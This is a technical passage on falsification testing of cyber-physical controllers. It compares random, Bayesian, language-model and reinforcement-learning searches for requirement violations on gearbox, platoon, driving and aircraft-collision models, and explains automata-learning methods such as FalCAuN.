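The experiment used a simulated car whose neural network steered using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. Elimelech and colleagues had trained the network by trial and error to follow a winding track without a collision. Each search placed three small round obstacles on a short, medium or long track. They tried each method 20 times on each track and counted the environments tested and the control steps simulated, since a partial simulation takes fewer steps. The table gives the average number of tests, followed by the average number of control steps.

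| Search | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 84 / 3,009 | 182 / 11,564 | 240 / 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 / 3,457 | 193 / 12,586 | 211 / 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 / 2,199 | 123 / 7,901 | 156 / 14,411 |
| Meta-planning, random choices only | 117 / 3,731 | 135 / 7,192 | 195 / 14,547 |
| Meta-planning, the four steps above | 57 / 1,766 | 96 / 4,703 | 110 / 7,518 |

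On the long track, the four-step version simulated about a third as many control steps as random sampling. Most of this reduction came from testing fewer environments. Partial simulation also shortened the average test by about a quarter, from 91 control steps to 68.

A fuller version also compared the paths of the cars when it chose a node. This made each expansion of the tree more productive on the medium and long tracks, but the comparison required simulating extra environments, and the total effort was similar.

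The advantage over Bayesian optimisation is less certain than it looks in the table, because that method ran with its software's default settings. The failures were also fairly common, since random sampling needed only 240 tests even on the long track. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about failures that occur once in a million environments.

### A language model as the search method

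None of these searches uses the fact that one input is a throttle. LLM-Falsifier, the tool that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues developed, gives this information to a language model. Before each simulation, it sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with one scenario. For the 120 mph requirement, the full prompt contains:

- the formula, with an instruction to look for negative robustness;
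- the name, range and time of each of the ten inputs, such as the throttle level at 0 seconds, from 0 to 100;
- the inputs and robustness of the ten most recent runs;
- the car's speed at the control points in each of those runs;
- the critical time of each run and the speed at that moment.

The critical time is the moment that determines the robustness. For "always", it is when the inner formula's robustness is lowest, and for "eventually", when it is highest. For "and", it is the critical time of the part with the lower robustness. In the near miss at 119.6 mph, the critical time is 20 seconds, which gives the model evidence that the car was still gaining speed when the time limit expired.

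The critical time takes more care to find in nested formulas. The formula always[0,10] eventually[1,3] (x ≥ 0) requires x to reach zero or above at some point one to three seconds after every moment in the first ten seconds. In an example from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, the worst moment is at 2 seconds, but the highest value of x in the window that follows occurs at 3 seconds, so the critical time is 3 seconds. Lowering x there reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54.

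They used OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano to test how much each part of the prompt contributes, making ten attempts per requirement with at most 100 simulations per attempt. The table shows the number of successful attempts and the mean number of simulations per successful attempt. The second requirement is the conditional one from the earlier robustness example, and the third concerns the gaps between five cars driving in a line.

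| Prompt | 120 mph limit | 35 mph if engine speed stays low | Gaps between five cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed inputs and robustness only | 9, 25.2 | 7, 42.6 | 10, 12.0 |
| Names and formula added | 10, 1.4 | 9, 33.9 | 5, 59.0 |
| Output values added | 10, 1.4 | 10, 15.3 | 4, 49.5 |
| Critical time added | 10, 1.2 | 10, 9.7 | 7, 29.0 |

For the 120 mph limit, nearly all the improvement came from giving the model the names and the formula, which are enough to suggest full throttle and no braking. Violating the conditional requirement takes a throttle setting that gains speed quickly without revving the engine too high, so it helped to show the model how the car had responded. For the five cars, the longer prompts made the search worse.

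Some of the model's success does not depend on input names. On one requirement for a neural-network controller, gpt-5-nano found a violation with its first scenario in every attempt, even when the inputs were unnamed. Random sampling had found none in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The model may have succeeded because language models tend to propose extreme or round values, which uniform sampling almost never draws. A tester can check whether extreme values cause a violation by first running a few scenarios with every input at its minimum or maximum.

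For the main comparison, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used the full prompt and a larger model, gpt-5-mini, on 21 requirements. LLM-Falsifier ranked first or tied for first on 14, although it was limited to 100 simulations and the competition's tools were allowed 1,500. On six requirements, the first scenario was a counterexample in every attempt. The benchmarks are public, so the model may have seen them in training.

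It found nothing on four requirements:

- Two were the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements, with their flat robustness.
- The steam condenser has a neural-network controller that must keep the pressure within a narrow band. No tested language model found a violation.
- Another neural network holds a magnet in the air and must bring it close to a target position. Under the normal tolerance of 0.005 plus 3% of the target, LLM-Falsifier succeeded once in ten attempts, while random sampling always succeeded, after 39 simulations on average. The requirement it never broke allows 4% and is harder to violate.

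A language model also takes time to reply. With gpt-5-mini, each iteration on the gearbox took about 82 seconds. LLM-Falsifier needed 3.3 iterations on average to break the 35 mph requirement, or about four and a half minutes, while random sampling needed 74 simulations. If a simulation takes less than about four seconds, random sampling finishes first.

GLLMPro, which entered the competition in 2026, works similarly but uses the larger GPT-5 and requests up to eight scenarios at a time. Before running them, it discards any that repeat earlier tests or break the input limits. The table compares it with three other searches under the competition's fixed input shapes, which hold each gearbox pedal setting for at least five seconds. Each entry gives the mean number of simulations in successful attempts, with the number of successes in brackets if there were fewer than ten.

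| Requirement | Random | ConBO-LS | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 mph limit | none | 1,132 (5) | 473 (8) | 1 |
| First gear | 20.5 | 10.1 | 34.0 | 36.4 |
| Fourth gear | 47.9 | 37.4 | 40.4 | 161 |
| 35 mph if engine speed stays low | 157 | 305 | 108 | 31 |
| Magnet, 4% tolerance | 358 (4) | none | 809 (5) | 170 |

GLLMPro and random sampling both broke the two gear requirements every time, and random sampling needed fewer simulations. This suggests that LLM-Falsifier failed on those requirements partly because of its input shape. On the magnet, GLLMPro needed 170 simulations on average, which is more than LLM-Falsifier's entire budget, so the smaller budget may explain why LLM-Falsifier failed there.

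Both studies used only language models from 2025. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that larger models with more reasoning usually did better. On one requirement for the five cars, gpt-5-mini succeeded in all ten attempts and gpt-5-nano in only one. The failures above may therefore not apply to newer models.

### Language models that write driving scenarios

A language model can also direct the other vehicles in a driving test. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two models to do this in the driving simulator CARLA. The car under test drives on a multi-lane road with two other cars. For each of the other cars, a scenario lists six pairs of a target speed and a position. The position is one of eight around the car under test, such as front left or directly behind. Each pair applies for ten seconds.

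A small model, gpt-5-nano, writes ten scenarios at a time. A program checks their format, CARLA runs them, and the results go into the next prompt. If the collision rate or the time to collision over the last ten runs stops improving, a larger model, gpt-5-mini, reads the recent results and writes one line of advice for gpt-5-nano. The advice might be to have one car cut in while the other blocks the escape route.

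Ghazal and colleagues tested CARLA's built-in autopilot at target speeds of 60 and 48 mph, running ten searches of about 450 scenarios at each speed. About 91% of their scenarios ended in a collision at the 60 mph target and 90% at the 48 mph target. PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that uses the same grid of positions, reached 78% and 81%. ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback from the simulator, reached 52% and 76%. On average, PAFOT found more collisions per hour of simulated driving, but its results varied more from search to search.

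The experiment does not show that the larger model helped. At 60 mph, scenarios written with its advice made up 77% of collisions, but also 78% of scenarios. Their collision rate was 90.8%, compared with 92.6% for scenarios written without advice. The comparison is somewhat biased against the larger model, since it gave advice when the search had stalled. But one target was an average time to collision of 12 seconds, and the averages were 17 and 19, so it gave advice most of the time.

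Unlike violations of the 120 mph limit, many of the collisions counted in the 90% rate may reveal no fault in the autopilot, because the other cars may leave it no escape. Ghazal and colleagues classed a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least five metres of free space to one side or enough room ahead to stop. By this rough rule, 40% of the collisions at 60 mph were avoidable, and 80% of those at 48 mph.

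LLM-Falsifier and Teach-to-Crash therefore suit different tasks. LLM-Falsifier chooses numbers for an exact formula and receives a graded score. Teach-to-Crash arranges encounters between vehicles and judges each encounter mainly by whether and how soon the vehicles collide. This approach requires no temporal logic but leaves more work after the search.

### Choosing a search

The choice of search method depends first on how long each simulation takes. If each takes one second, 1,500 simulations take 25 minutes, so random sampling and CMA-ES are sensible first choices, especially on several computers. If each takes an hour, 1,500 simulations take two months on one computer. Running 100 is then more realistic, and spending a minute or two on choosing each scenario adds little to the total time, so Bayesian optimisation or a language model is more suitable. If even 100 simulations are too many,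 the tester can do most of the search on a surrogate model.

The choice of method then depends on the form of the scenario. Bayesian optimisation suits scenarios described by roughly ten continuous numbers or fewer. With several dozen numbers, the tester can start with constant inputs and add control points, or switch to CMA-ES. If the scenario is a collection of objects and the simulator can resume from a saved state, meta-planning removes the need for a fixed list of numbers and avoids much of the repeated simulation.

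Knowledge of the system can matter more than both considerations. If a language model or an engineer can guess from the input names what would cause a violation, a few of their proposals are worth trying before any numerical search. This helps much less when the names are meaningless codes. ForeSee is a better choice when a formula combines quantities on different scales, and ConBO-LS is better when many requirements apply to one expensive simulator.

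On the gear requirements, none of the three guided searches in the competition table was much faster than random sampling, and GLLMPro was slower. For these requirements, changing the input shape or how the formula measures a near miss will probably help more than changing the search.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues propose using a language model to find a promising region and a numerical optimiser to refine the values. This could help in cases like the near miss at 119.6 mph, where the language model's approach was right and only the exact throttle settings remained to be found.

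## Training an adversary to produce hard scenarios

An adversary chooses its actions while the simulator runs, whereas the searches described so far choose the whole scenario beforehand. It is a learned policy, usually a neural network, that observes the situation at each time step and picks what the surroundings do next, such as how hard the car in front brakes. Training adjusts the policy so that its actions make the controller fail.

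An adversary can react to the controller, for instance by braking just as the car behind speeds up, and the same trained network can attack from many starting states. The tester can record the adversary's actions and replay any failure as an ordinary scenario. The drawback is that training requires extra simulations. The result can also be ambiguous, because when an adversary finds no failure, the controller may be safe or the adversary may have learned too little to find one.

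### An attacker and a defender that learn together

In *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020) train two networks against each other. One network, the attacker, controls the surroundings, and the other, the defender, controls the system. The training therefore produces both a controller and a generator of tests for it.

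The requirement covers a short window of h time steps, and a training run lasts H steps. The score of a run, J, is the sum of the robustness values of all its windows:

J = ρ(window from step 0) + ρ(window from step 1) + … + ρ(window from step H − h)

Training changes the attacker's weights to lower J and the defender's weights to raise it, which makes the problem a min-max game. In both of their experiments, H is 40, h is 10 and a step lasts 0.05 seconds. A training run therefore lasts two seconds, and J adds up 31 half-second windows. Each round of training has four steps:

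1. Draw a random starting state.
2. Simulate 40 steps with both networks acting. The attacker also receives random numbers, which allow its behaviour to vary.
3. Compute J and adjust the attacker's weights to lower it.
4. Simulate twice more, adjusting the defender's weights after each run to raise J.

Training adjusts the weights using backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change J. The weights affect J through the motion of the physical system, so the calculation has to differentiate the equations of motion. The method as described therefore needs a differentiable simulator and can't use most black-box ones.

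The defender gets two updates for each attacker update because it learns little from an attacker that always wins. Bortolussi and colleagues tuned this ratio by hand and found that it strongly affected the results.

The method's only formal part is scoring runs with signal temporal logic, and the paper describes the resulting controller as "without any worst-case guarantee".

### A balancing pole and a pair of cars

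In the first experiment, a cart must keep a pole upright while staying close to a moving target. The attacker moves the target and sets the friction between the cart and its track. Bortolussi and colleagues tested the trained defender from 1,000 random starting states for 200 steps each, five times the length of a training run. The defender met both requirements every time. A classical sliding mode controller did worse overall and broke a requirement in a few runs.

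In the second experiment, the attacker drives the leading car of a platoon, a group of vehicles travelling close together, and the defender drives the car behind. The follower must keep its distance within fixed limits, and in a harder version it must also limit its energy use. The tests against the attacker again used 1,000 starting points, each run for 200 steps, and the defender's robustness was generally much higher than a classical controller's. In an example where the leader ignored the follower, both controllers stayed safe, but the defender drove inefficiently.

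These comparisons are hard to interpret. The defender had practised against this attacker, which favours the defender, but the attacker had never trained against the classical controller and may have missed that controller's worst weaknesses. Training a new attacker against each controller would be fairer. On the cart, the rate of 20 decisions per second may have hurt the classical controller. The defender's force also switched rapidly back and forth, which could wear out a real motor. Passing 1,000 tests against one attacker puts a limit on the likely failure rate only for that attacker and that way of sampling the starts.

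### How a sum can hide a failure

Summing the windows' robustness values gives the networks something to learn from at every moment, but it can rank runs in the wrong order. For example, a run with four windows whose values are 1, 1, 1 and −0.1 has a sum of 2.9, although it violates the requirement in the last window. A run whose four values are all 0.5 has a lower sum, 2.0, but no violation.

Training rewards the attacker for lowering the sum, so it favours the second run, even though that run is not a counterexample. It rewards the defender for raising the sum, so it favours the run with the failure. The final tests avoid this problem because they use a different measure. They check whether the requirement held throughout the run, which depends on the lowest window value. That value is −0.1 in the run with the failure and 0.5 in the other.

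Bortolussi and colleagues chose the sum because a single score would penalise a controller throughout the run for one bad moment. They also combine requirements in a weighted sum, which has the same weakness. In the energy version of the platoon, distance has a weight of 0.98 and energy 0.02, so a comfortable distance can easily outweigh excessive energy use.

### Falsification as a sequence of decisions

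The controller under test is usually finished, so only the adversary needs to learn. Reinforcement learning suits this case because it learns by trial and error and does not need the system's equations. It treats falsification as a sequential decision problem with four elements:

- The state is what the adversary observes, such as the gearbox model's speed, engine speed and gear.
- The action is the next piece of input, such as the throttle and brake settings for the next five seconds.
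- The reward is a number that the adversary receives after each action.
- An episode is one complete simulation.

The adversary learns to choose actions that maximize total reward over an episode. If an episode contains no violation, the search discards the inputs but keeps what the adversary has learned.

Yamagata, Liu and colleagues developed an early form of this approach in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which extends a 2018 paper of the same title. Their reward at each step is e^(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the robustness of the requirement's inner formula at that step. The reward is positive when the run violates the formula and rises steeply as the violation gets worse.

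The reward has to come from a partial run, which is a problem for formulas that refer to the future. Suppose the gap between two cars must stay above 8 for five seconds, starting at some point in the next 30 seconds. Evaluating that formula requires 35 seconds of the run. Yamagata and colleagues therefore score the formula as it applied 35 seconds earlier. With a decision every five seconds, the reward arrives seven decisions late, and the adversary has to learn which earlier action led to it.

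The exponential makes the total reward depend mostly on the worst moments, but it doesn't fully solve the problem with sums. In the four-window example, the exponentials add up to 2.21 for the run with the failure and 2.43 for the safe run, so the safe run still gets the higher reward. Using e^(−2ρ) instead gives 1.63 and 1.47, which ranks the run with the failure higher. This may matter little in practice, since Yamagata and colleagues found no significant difference between multipliers of ρ from 0.125 to 4 on a model of five cars driving in a line.

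They tested two learning algorithms. A3C learns a policy directly and, in their version, has a memory of earlier observations. DDQN estimates the future reward of each possible action from the latest observation alone. They compared both with random sampling and with the cross-entropy method, which samples scenarios from a distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards the best ones. Each search could use up to 200 simulations. The table shows the percentage of searches that succeeded and, in brackets, the median number of simulations those searches used.

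| Requirement | A3C | DDQN | Random | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars: last gap never above 40 | 100 (3) | 100 (3) | 0 | 100 (29) |
| Five cars: last gap keeps returning to 8 or more | 24 (94.5) | 36 (108.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Gearbox: speed limit over 100 seconds | 42 (16) | 100 (82) | 0 | 0 |
| Gearbox: no quick return to second gear | 70 (8.5) | 47 (62) | 100 (22) | 75 (9) |
| Engine: fuel mixture recovers after a sudden pedal movement | 45 (30) | 0 | 100 (48) | 80 (53) |

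(The pedals could change every ten seconds in the third row, every second in the fourth and every five seconds in the others.)

Reinforcement learning did best where one steady strategy works. Breaking the speed limit requires sustained throttle, and throttle settings chosen independently at random rarely stay high for long. Yamagata and colleagues found that holding both pedals fully down broke another gearbox requirement, which random sampling and the cross-entropy method mostly failed to break. They did not compare their method with a few runs that hold each input at its minimum or maximum, which would have found the same violation with much less computation.

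On the engine model, random sampling was at least as good as either learning algorithm on every requirement. The adversary observed only the control error and the operating mode. The error had usually settled long before the next decision, so by then the adversary had little to learn from.

The adversary's input made an even larger difference on the five-car model. The adversaries in the table received every car's position. When adversaries received only the robustness, both algorithms performed exactly like random sampling and never broke either of the table's two five-car requirements.

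### Rewarding the steps that cause a violation

CRLFal, which entered the annual competition in 2026, changes the reward using a causation monitor. This algorithm measures, at each step, how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation.

With the 120 mph limit, suppose the car reaches 118 mph, slows to 60 and then climbs to 110. The lowest robustness so far stays at 2 after the car reaches 118 mph, so a reward based on it would be the same at 60 mph as at 110. A reward based on the current step would be higher at 110 mph, where the margin is 10, than at 60 mph, where it is 60, so the adversary could learn that accelerating again helped.

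Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use causation-guided rewards for the opposite task, training a controller to satisfy a formula.

CRLFal uses two networks that work together. The actor reads the system's outputs and chooses the next input, while the critic estimates the total reward that will follow. In the competition, each search stopped after at most 100 simulations, compared with 1,500 for random sampling. The count for CRLFal includes the simulations used to train the adversary.

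Khandait and colleagues report results for 16 requirements on the gearbox and the five cars. CRLFal found a violation in all ten attempts on 15 of them and in eight of ten on the other. The table gives the mean number of simulations per successful attempt, with the number of successes in brackets if it was below ten.

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|
| 120 mph limit | none | 30.7 |
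| First gear | 20.5 | 40.7 |
| Third gear | 1.5 | 13 |
| Fourth gear | 47.9 | 23.3 |
| 50 mph if engine speed stays low | 472 | 53.3 |
| Five cars: last gap never above 40 | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| Five cars: last gap keeps returning to 8 or more | none | 43.6 (8) |

Both five-car requirements also appear in the earlier experiment, so the results can be roughly compared. On the harder requirement, CRLFal succeeded in eight of ten attempts with 100 simulations, while A3C and DDQN succeeded in 24% and 36% of searches with 200 simulations. The new reward may explain the improvement, but the inputs also changed. Yamagata and colleagues joined the pedal settings with straight lines, while the competition holds each setting constant.

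The random sampling results suggest that this change was important. On the easier requirement, random sampling went from no successes in 100 searches to ten successes in ten, after about 16 simulations on average. Testing the effect of the reward alone would require running the same networks on the same inputs with ordinary robustness as the reward.

### An adversary in traffic

A driving test proves little if the adversary simply rams the car under test. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) instead require the adversary to bring two other vehicles dangerously close together while keeping itself safe. They write this goal as a temporal logic formula, so positive robustness here means that the attack succeeded.

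The adversary drives in front of vehicles that use adaptive cruise control and an automatic lane-changing rule. It observes 346 numbers from simulated laser scanners and controls its own acceleration and steering. The reward for success or failure comes only at the end of the run. Until then, the adversary receives rewards for moving forward and for speed, which are weak indicators of whether a crash is getting closer.

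Chang and colleagues compared this adversary with the cross-entropy method on a single-lane platoon and a multi-lane highway. They repeated each test four times with 1,000 samples. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

| Scenario and method | Counterexamples per 1,000 samples | Seconds per simulation | Counterexamples per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
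| Platoon, reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Highway, cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Highway, reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

The learned adversary found more failures per simulation than cross-entropy on the highway, where it could steer as well as brake. But its simulations took over three times as long, so cross-entropy found more failures per hour in both scenarios. The paper also concludes that the learned adversary's failures were more realistic, because its driving differed less from a normal driver's. On the highway the difference scores were 0.009 and 0.087, but their standard deviations were 0.17 and 0.15, so the evidence for this is weak.

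### Searching for the most likely failure

Some failures say little about a controller because almost any controller would fail. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing deals with this by looking for the most likely path to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, assume that the tester has a probability model of the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the choices of other drivers. The adversary chooses the disturbances and receives these rewards:

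- at each step before the end, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose;
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the run is a failure;
- at the end, minus the miss distance if it is not, where the miss distance measures how close the run came to failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward is higher for more likely paths. Suppose that two gusts, each with probability 0.1, would cause a failure. The natural logarithms of their probabilities add up to −4.6. A swerve with probability 0.001 followed by an ordinary event with probability 0.9 would also cause a failure, but its total is −7.0, so training favors the gusts.

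The bonus for reaching a failure must be large enough to outweigh the failing path's lower probability. Suppose the best failing path has a total log-probability of −40, while a more ordinary path has −20 and a miss distance of 10, which is subtracted from its score. Without a bonus, the near miss scores −30 and the failure scores −40, so the near miss ranks higher. A bonus of 100 raises the failure's score to 60.

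Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the existing system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The software under test was available only as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the search could not save a state and return to it, or set each disturbance directly. Instead, the adversary chose a seed for the simulator's random number generator at each step. The seed fixes every random draw at that step, so replaying a sequence of seeds reproduces the same encounter. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives another reason for using seeds, which is that controlling the simulator's sensor,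 aircraft and pilot models one by one would be complicated.

Monte Carlo tree search, which ForeSee also uses to select parts of a formula, chose the seeds and sometimes added a new one at random. But similar seeds do not produce similar disturbances, so the search cannot make a promising gust slightly stronger and can only draw another one.

The simulated pilots flew according to a statistical model built from US radar data. They obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search ran 2,000 simulations for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters chosen as likely to lead to a near collision. It found a near collision in 18 of them. In the other 82, either no near collision was possible or the search missed it.

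Both the starting positions and the search favoured failures, so the 18% figure is not an estimate of risk. In a separate evaluation of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 0.017%, a fifth lower than that of TCAS.

Lee and colleagues grouped the failures by hand. In one type, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X later reversed its instruction, but the reversal came too late because of the pilot's delay. This helps developers by identifying a specific interaction between the software and the delay.

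A differential version of the method looks for failures in a new system that an old one avoids. It runs both systems in parallel with the same seeds. The reward rises when the new system fails and falls when the old one does, so the method is suitable for checking whether an update has introduced a problem.

### Signs of a bad adversary

An adversary that finds one reliable way to cause a crash may keep repeating it, because an ordinary reward does not favour finding others. The attacker of Bortolussi and colleagues uses random numbers, which allow variety, but its objective does not reward variety, so the network can learn to ignore them. A tester can check for this by grouping the failures by which vehicles collided, when, and after what manoeuvre. Counting the failures is not enough, since 500 crashes may all have the same cause. If nearly all the failures fall into one group, the tester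 can exclude that manoeuvre and train again.

A weak attacker can make a controller look safe. In the five-car experiment, adversaries that observed only the robustness failed in all 100 searches, although the same algorithms needed a median of three simulations to succeed when they could observe the cars. Joint training adds a risk because whoever tunes it also controls the attacker's strength. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest automating the tuning by maximising the percentage of safe runs, but weakening the attacker would also raise that percentage.

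A simple hand-written attacker is a good check on a trained one. In the platoon, both cars can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. Suppose the leader starts at 16 metres per second and the follower starts four metres behind it at 18. Ignoring friction, they need 25.6 and 32.4 metres to stop, so if the leader brakes fully until it stops, the follower will hit it even if it reacts instantly. By the same rough calculation, about three in ten of the permitted starts make a collision unavoidable if the leader does this. If a follower avoids a collision from nearly all the permitted starts, its attacker has not learned to brake and keep braking. Two-second training runs may contribute to this, because the cars take more than three seconds to stop.

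After training the defender, the tester can also freeze it and train a new attacker from scratch, with a larger network and more updates. Running the attacker against a controller with a known fault shows whether the attacker can find a fault.

Implausible behaviour is harder to rule out, because an adversary exploits whatever the simulator allows. In the cart experiment, the attacker can change the friction at every step in response to the pole's movement, but friction on a real track doesn't change this way. Adaptive stress testing discourages unlikely actions, but only those that its probability model rates as unlikely. Some of the simulated pilots first steered against their instructions and then complied, because the model let them fly freely during the five-second delay. Lee and colleagues judged this behaviour very unlikely in practice.

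The model's probabilities can also differ from expert judgement. Lee and colleagues described one failure, which combined a sharp turn with a fast descent, as operationally very rare. Yet its probability density under the model was 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, about 12 times that of the altitude-crossing failure. The encounters differed in length, however, which makes their densities hard to compare.

Another approach is to filter the adversary's actions. *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that manages drone traffic. The adversary proposes a drone and a disturbance. A separate component removes proposals that break rules set by experts and balances the choices across drones and types of disturbance, which helps prevent repetition. In a 700-hour simulation study, the method found vulnerabilities over eight times as efficiently as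 testing guided by experts.

Finally, a comparison may leave out the simulations used to train the adversary. An adversary that causes a crash in every other run may have needed thousands of training runs first. The cart experiment takes 1,500 short runs, in 500 rounds of three, before testing begins. The aircraft study used 200,000 simulated encounters. Chang and colleagues give the number of failures per 1,000 samples without saying how much training came first. Adversaries that learn from old test records, as the drone one does, also depend on the simulations that produced those records.

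A fair count of the simulations needed to train an adversary includes every run from the untrained network to the first counterexample, plus those used in failed attempts at tuning. Yamagata and colleagues avoided the tuning runs by leaving nearly all settings at their defaults. Training is easier to justify if the tester will reuse the adversary from many starting states or on later versions of the controller, although each new version may require more training.

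## Learning a model of the system and checking it formally

The searches and adversaries described so far run the simulator for every scenario they try, which is impractical when each run is slow. Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, describe a satellite simulation that covers 24 hours of flight and takes about 84 minutes.A surrogate model can replace most of these slow runs. Most methods that use one repeat the same loop:

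1. Run the system on one or more scenarios and record the inputs and outputs.
2. Fit a surrogate to the recordings.
3. Search the surrogate for a scenario that violates the requirement.
4. Run that scenario on the system. If the system violates the requirement too, the counterexample is real and the search stops.
5. If it does not, the counterexample is spurious. Add the new recording to the data, fit the surrogate again and return to step 3.

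Menghi and colleagues based this loop on counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a formal verification technique. That technique starts from a simplified model that allows everything the original can do and more, so if the simplified model never breaks a requirement, neither does the original. A surrogate fitted to data lacks this property, because the system may do things that never appeared in the recordings. Step 4 identifies failures that exist only in the surrogate, but it can't find system failures that the surrogate misses.

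### Black-box checking

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis introduced black-box checking, which learns a model of a system and applies model checking to it. Waga (2020) adapted it to cyber-physical systems in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* and built the tool FalCAuN.

The learned model is a Mealy machine. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and specifies an output and the next state for each state and input symbol. Pedal positions and speeds vary continuously, so the user supplies two mappers to translate between them and the machine's symbols. The input mapper turns each symbol into a pedal setting, such as full throttle with no brake. The output mapper reduces the measurements to the facts the requirement mentions, such as whether the speed is above 120 mph.

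The learning algorithm uses two kinds of query. A membership query is a request for the system's output on a particular input sequence, and one simulation answers it. An equivalence query is a check that the learned machine and the system produce the same output for every input sequence. An exact check is normally impossible for a black box, so the tool runs more simulations to search for an input sequence on which the outputs differ.

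### A machine small enough to learn by hand

In an invented example, a car is cruising just below a speed limit. In each two-second period the driver applies either full throttle or none, and the output is "fast" or "slow". A limiter cuts the engine after three consecutive periods of full throttle. The requirement is that the car is never "fast" for four periods in a row.

The learner tries both inputs after a few short histories:

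| Inputs so far | Output if the next input is "none" | Output if the next input is "full" |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | slow | fast |
| none | slow | fast |
| full | fast | fast |
| full, none | slow | fast |
| full, full | fast | fast |

The histories fall into two groups, so the first machine has two states. The input "full" puts it in the second state, and each further "full" keeps it there with the output "fast". In this model the car can stay fast forever, so the model checker returns "full, full, full, full" as a violation. The counterexample is spurious because the same inputs on the real system produce "fast, fast, fast, slow" when the limiter cuts in.

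The replay also shows what was wrong with the machine. After "full", two more periods of full throttle are both fast. After "full, full", the second of them is slow. These two histories must therefore lead to different states. Once the learner has separated them and tried both inputs from the new states, the machine looks like this:

| State | "none" | "full" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | slow, stay in 1 | fast, go to 2 |
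| 2 | fast, go to 1 | fast, go to 3 |
| 3 | fast, go to 1 | fast, go to 4 |
| 4 | slow, go to 1 | slow, go to 1 |

The model checker now returns the inputs "full, full, none, full", for which every output is fast, and a replay confirms this. The limiter is faulty because lifting off the throttle for one period resets its count before the car has slowed down.

### What the machine saves, and what it costs

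With FalCAuN's competition settings for the gearbox model, the driver chooses one of six pedal combinations every two seconds. Over 20 seconds, that makes 6^10 possible sequences, or about 60 million. Running them all at one second each would take almost two years.

A machine with 500 states has only 3,000 transitions. The model checker follows these transitions while tracking the formula, so it covers all 60 million sequences without running any of them. This works because many histories end in the same state. In the example above, every history that ends with "none" leads to state 1.

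The saving depends on how many states the learned machine needs. In Waga's gearbox experiments, each sequence had 30 steps with four possible pedal combinations at each step, so there were more than 10^18 possible sequences. The machines had about 20 states on average for a group of gear requirements and about 1,900 for 36 variants of a conditional speed requirement. The speed variants used many different thresholds, so the machine had to distinguish more outputs.

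Learning with a finer input grid also takes more work. Five throttle values and three brake values would make 15 combinations, so the learner would have to determine 15 transitions from each state instead of six. The machine might need more states as well.

### Using robustness to find disagreements

If the machine meets the requirement, FalCAuN compares it with the system. Random inputs can reveal differences, but they seldom trigger a rare failure. Waga's improvement uses the fact that any input sequence that makes the system violate a requirement the machine meets also reveals a difference between them. FalCAuN therefore looks for sequences with low robustness on the real system, using a genetic algorithm that handles 150 sequences at a time.

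Waga tested this version against one that used random inputs for the comparison, plain random sampling, and Breach. The table shows how many requirements each method made the system violate, averaged over ten searches.

| Requirements on the gearbox | Random sampling | FalCAuN, random comparison | FalCAuN, genetic algorithm | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine speed limits from 100 to 120 mph | 5.7 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
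| Five minimum speeds in third gear | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Nine bans on going fast and then slowing sharply | 0.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Twelve minimum times in a gear | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |

Most of the improvement over random sampling came from learning a state machine, since the version that compared the machine with the system on random inputs did nearly as well as the version guided by robustness. The comparison with Breach is less clear because Breach had 15 minutes for each requirement, while FalCAuN had four hours for each group of requirements. Breach also searched all pedal positions, whereas FalCAuN used only the extremes.

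Learning helps most when there are many similar requirements. For 18 variants of the conditional speed requirement, FalCAuN with the genetic algorithm took 3.2 minutes on average and Breach took 12.5. For two variants, FalCAuN took 3.5 minutes and Breach took 3.1. FalCAuN was much slower on the nine speed limits, taking 69 minutes while Breach took 12.

A machine learned for one requirement is less dependable for another. Waga checked ten machines learned for the conditional speed requirement against four new formulas each. The model checker found a violation in 34 of the 40 checks, but only five of these violations also occurred in the real system. The sequences usually brought the real system close to a violation, so they could still be useful starting points for a search.

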